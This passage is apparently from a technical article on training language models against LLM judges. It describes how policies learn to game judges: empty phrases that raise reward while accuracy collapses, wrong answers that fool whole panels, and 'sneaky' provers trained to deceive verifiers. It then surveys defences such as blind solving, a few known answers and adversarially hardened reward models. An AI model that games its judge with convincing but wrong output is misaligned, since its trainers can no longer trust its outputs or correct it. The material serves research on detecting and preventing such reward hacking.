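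Solving a problem takes more compute than giving a short verdict. In the Gemma test, the blind judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge only 256, so part of the blind judge's advantage may come from longer reasoning. However, one blind solution can be used to grade every answer to the same question. With a frozen judge, the method amounts to writing an answer key in advance, and in Zhou's case about 7% of that key would be wrong.

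It offers much less protection if the policy itself is the blind judge, with the same weights and way of answering. The chance that an answer passes is then the policy's probability of giving it, which is the agreement reward again. A policy that answers 1 to every question would get the maximum reward. The bound still holds, but it allows F to reach 1 because s has fallen to zero. Zhou's judge avoided this because it could reason and the policy could not.

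### Where commit-first judging fails

The judge has to be able to solve the task. Zhou tested this on the programming problems, where Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge picked the best. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge could not rely on exact matching. It sketched its own algorithm and then gave a verdict on each program. In a control condition, it had to write a complete program first. The table gives the judge–truth gap for the selected programs.

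| Qwen3 judge | Ordinary verdict | Own sketch first | Own program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4B | not tested | 0.308 | not tested |
| 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| 14B | not tested | 0.225 | 0.197 |

The 1.7B judge got slightly worse, probably because most of its own solutions were wrong and gave it a bad standard of comparison. The 8B judge improved, but a considerable gap remained, and the 14B judge did little better. The bound doesn't apply here because the judge still decides for itself whether a program is good enough. The same problem arises with essays, advice and proofs, which have no final answer to match.

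### Knowledge behind a bad verdict

The Qwen3-4B judge's ordinary verdicts barely distinguished the trained policy's correct answers from its false ones, but when the judge solved the problems blind, its discrimination on the same answers was 0.96. The judge could find the right answers but did not use that ability when it read a finished solution, which helps to explain why it approved false ones.

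A trainer who finds that a judge's verdicts have become worthless should therefore have the judge solve some of the problems itself before concluding that it has lost the knowledge. If a live judge can no longer solve problems it solved before training, the damage is real, and a better judging prompt won't be enough to fix it. Zhou's result doesn't rule out such damage in other training runs, especially long ones in which the judge's weights change.

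### Why more judges do not remove shared errors

A policy that fools one judge might not fool several. If three judges each accepted half of the wrong answers and their errors were independent, all three would accept only one wrong answer in eight. But judges that respond to the same surface qualities make many of the same errors.

Suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall (F = 0.5), but all three now accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5% of them. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, this share rises to 73%.

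Zhou proves a general version. Let s now stand for how plausible a wrong answer looks, and q_i(s) for the probability that judge i accepts it. If every q_i stays level or rises with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

F(all judges accept) = E[ Π q_i(s) ] ≥ Π E[ q_i(s) ]

The right-hand side is what the rate would be if the errors were independent. Majority votes and averages have the same problem. Any rule in which an extra approval never counts against an answer will accept the answers that every judge is almost certain to accept, and training moves the policy toward those answers.

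Zhou's measurements fit this account. Zhou used a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone. When the panel's verdict was the reward, the panel accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 73% after. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% before and 85% after, although the policy was no more accurate. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that convince judges in general.

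Rentschler and Roberts averaged the log-probability of "Yes" over four judges: the policy being trained and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. A single judge can lower this average sharply, because the logarithm of a probability near zero is a large negative number. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but in a long training run accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had found empty phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

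Panels are more useful when no policy is training against them. On the programming problems, the full panel of three judges accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with 26% for the best single judge, though 16% was still more than twice the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. Tan and colleagues' method, which pools the answers of two policies rather than the verdicts of judges, kept improving as they increased the training set from 8,000 to about a million samples.

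Training can collapse even when the judge scores the reasoning and not just the final answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested three such reward models on Qwen3-1.7B-Base without answer labels, and in every case accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 40 steps.

### Showing the judge a few right answers

Rentschler and Roberts found that a small number of known answers helped more than the panel. For a random share of the training questions, they put the right answer in the judging prompt before asking whether the policy's answer was correct. Accuracy stayed stable in a long run when 10% of the prompts included the right answer. With 1%, it declined only slightly, and the collapse did not occur.

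Surprisingly, 1% was enough, perhaps because the reward is logarithmic. Suppose an empty phrase raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99. The reward rises by only about 0.1. If the judge can see the right answer, it might give the same wrong answer a probability of 0.00001, lowering the reward by about 11.5. In this invented example, that loss outweighs the small gains on other questions even when only one question in a hundred has a known answer. Standard GRPO would remove most of this effect, because it divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation.

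How much a few labels help also depends on the kind of exploit. An empty phrase works on many questions, so punishing it on a few can discourage it everywhere. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, rejecting a wrong string on one problem made that string less likely on others. Labels on 1% of the questions would help less against arithmetic errors that differ from one question to the next.

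Labelling randomly chosen questions has also failed in another setting. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on majority votes and replaced the votes on some questions with true answers. Training still collapsed when they chose these questions at random or by the spread of the model's answers, but it remained stable when they chose the questions where the true answer would change the update most. They measured this change as the distance between the advantages calculated from the true answer and those calculated from the majority vote.

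For example, if five of eight samples give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer and one gives another wrong answer, the distance is 5.3. If none of the samples is right, a true label can only cancel the mistaken update, and the distance is 2.8. If all eight give the same wrong answer, the distance is zero, because GRPO makes no update when the rewards are equal. A label is therefore most useful on a question the model sometimes gets right but usually gets wrong.

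The trainer can't calculate this distance without the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers agree. The method kept the votes that seemed reliable, obtained true labels for the most valuable of the other questions and discarded the rest. With true labels for 20% of the questions, it consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

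### Training the policy to judge as well

Dash and colleagues had the policy judge its own responses throughout training, but also trained it to judge accurately. Their method, Soft-SVeRL, has the judge vote several times on whether a response meets each requirement, and counts the requirement as met if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes". It also rewards the model for matching the known verdicts on labeled examples.

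Labeled examples collected in advance don't cover the policy's newest mistakes. Soft-SVeRL therefore adds replayed outputs, which are recent responses the judge has labeled itself. To limit errors, it uses only requirements on which at least 75% or at most 37.5% of the votes were "Yes". It also penalises "Yes" votes on responses that failed at least one requirement, which counteracts the pressure to approve everything.

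The table shows the results on IFEval, the instruction-following test, after 100 training steps.

| Training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.89% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labeled examples and replayed outputs, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labeled examples and replayed outputs, 8 votes | 77.02% |

The smaller penalty worked better. A large one may make the judge too strict, because when a response fails one requirement, the penalty also discourages "Yes" votes for the requirements it did meet. With 541 test prompts, each score has a standard error of nearly two points, so the individual steps in the table are weak evidence. The total gain of three points is more convincing, but the runs were too short to show that the method prevents a later collapse.

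External judges produced much larger gains. In 500 steps, frozen judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters raised the score to 84.2% and 85.0%, and a rule-based checker raised it to 88.9%. The self-judged runs were shorter, so the comparison isn't exact, but a trainer with access to a better judge should probably use it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a stronger judge reduced false approvals without eliminating them.

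Breaking the judgment into small checks also helped. The 20-billion-parameter judge's discrimination was 0.59 when it assessed one requirement at a time, compared with only 0.14 when it assessed whole responses. But the list of requirements has to be good. With the same judge, lists written by the starting policy led to a score of 75.1% after 200 steps, compared with 82.4% for lists written by the larger model DeepSeek R1.

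Other methods reward the judge for agreeing with ground truth on every training answer. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a policy and training a separate judge in this way. *V₁* (2026) trains one model in both roles and describes two ways this can fail. The judge may give every answer a score near 0.5, which is never badly wrong. The method prevents this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the truth. However, a judge that is 60% sure an answer is right then gets the most reward on average by giving it a score of at least 0.8, which is likely to worsen calibration. The policy may also start writing answers that are easy to judge but wrong. To prevent that, the method trains the judge only on pairs that include at least one right answer.

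These methods need so many ground-truth labels that the trainer could use them directly as the policy's reward. The main reason to train the judge as well is to use it later on questions without labels.

### Updating the judge with labels it did not produce

A frozen judge can't adapt as the policy's mistakes change, but a judge that learns from its own verdicts may reinforce its errors. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) updates a judge with preferences based on how the answers were produced. One model, the Challenger, invents difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The judge is a separate reward model that shares no weights with either.

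The judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs, and its own opinion doesn't affect how either is labeled. In the first, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

These labels were often wrong. Chu and colleagues compared them with the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8. When a label favored the Solver's answer, Claude agreed in 88% of the decided comparisons at first and in about 66% later. When a label favored the assembled answer, Claude agreed in only 21% at first, but in 70 to 80% toward the end. In the early rounds, most labels favoring the assembled answer therefore trained the judge toward the wrong preference.

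The system kept improving for ten rounds. The table gives the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with the frozen judge produced most of the gain, and for three rounds the frozen and updated judges gave nearly equal results. The frozen version then leveled off, which suggests that its judge could no longer distinguish the Solver's better answers from the worse ones. Updating the judge mattered most on open-ended tasks, where self-judged training is most attractive but the results are hardest to confirm because the tests have no answer key. The judge was already a capable reward model before the first round, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak judge could improve in the same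 way.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found a similar effect with a critic, a model that writes feedback to help the policy improve its next attempt. Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the policy together and gives the critic more reward when its feedback raises the policy's score. The policy's typical mistakes changed during training. When the researchers froze the critic, Qwen3-4B's results fell in all four test environments, by 8.3 points on average. In two of them, the policy did worse than one trained without a critic. This supports keeping a critic up to date, but it is only indirect evidence about judges, because a separate reward model supplied the scores in ECHO.

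### Training the judge against an opponent

A judge can also learn from wrong answers that a model wrote to deceive it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game in which a prover argues for an answer and a weaker verifier decides whether to believe it. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive because they had never needed to check anything.

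*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. The policy earns rewards for right answers that convince the judge when it plays the "helpful" role, and for wrong answers that convince the judge when it plays the "sneaky" role. After each round, a new judge trains on labeled answers from all earlier rounds, and the policy starts again against that judge.

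Deceiving the judge took more training over successive rounds, but this depended on the judge's size, measured by the computation used in pretraining. When the judge had a hundredth of the policy's computation, none of the researchers' attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. A judge with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. A judge as large as the policy did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge that resembles it, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, self-judged training is vulnerable to this problem, because the policy and the judge are the same model.

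They also ran a version closer to ordinary self-judged training, with no roles and only the judge's score as the reward. They trained the policy until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its right and wrong answers, labeled with ground truth, to train the next judge. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse with each round, even with a judge as large as the policy, though medium-sized judges benefited more. A trainer can therefore use a failed run to improve the judge, but needs an answer key to identify the failures.

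The game lowers accuracy because the policy has to write solutions that a small judge can follow. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original method reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

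Reward models for open-ended tasks can benefit from similar training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a policy to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. Later policies trained more stably against the improved model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Hardening the reward models more intensely did not significantly increase that preference further.

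### Choosing a repair

A trainer has the most options with an answer key for some of the questions. Part of the key should be reserved for the held-out audit, which is the only way to confirm that a repair has worked. If the rest covers most of the training questions, the trainer can use it as the reward and do without a judge. If it covers only a few percent, showing those answers to the judge is the easiest repair to try, since it changes only the prompt. Any further labels should go to questions on which the policy gives conflicting answers.

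Without an answer key, blind solving is the best-tested choice for tasks with a short final answer, provided the judge can solve them. The trainer should first measure the judge's accuracy on questions the policy gets wrong, because its error rate there is the upper limit on false acceptances. The trainer should also freeze the judge and choose one that is stronger than the policy or has more room to reason. If the judge fails on the same questions as the policy, its independent answer adds little.

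Some tasks are hard to solve but easy to check, like the Countdown puzzles on which Simonds and colleagues found a robust judging prompt. For these tasks, the trainer can divide the check into explicit requirements and use a program to verify as many as possible. A language model should judge only the rest, and the trainer still needs to test the judging prompt on answers from later in training.

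The hardest case is an open-ended task with no answer key, reliable solver or simple check. A stronger external judge is the most promising option, and J-Zero suggests updating it with labels that don't come from its own verdicts. People also have to label samples of the policy's answers throughout training, and their labels can help retrain the judge. If nobody can label the answers reliably, none of these repairs lets the trainer tell whether the policy is becoming more truthful or only more convincing.
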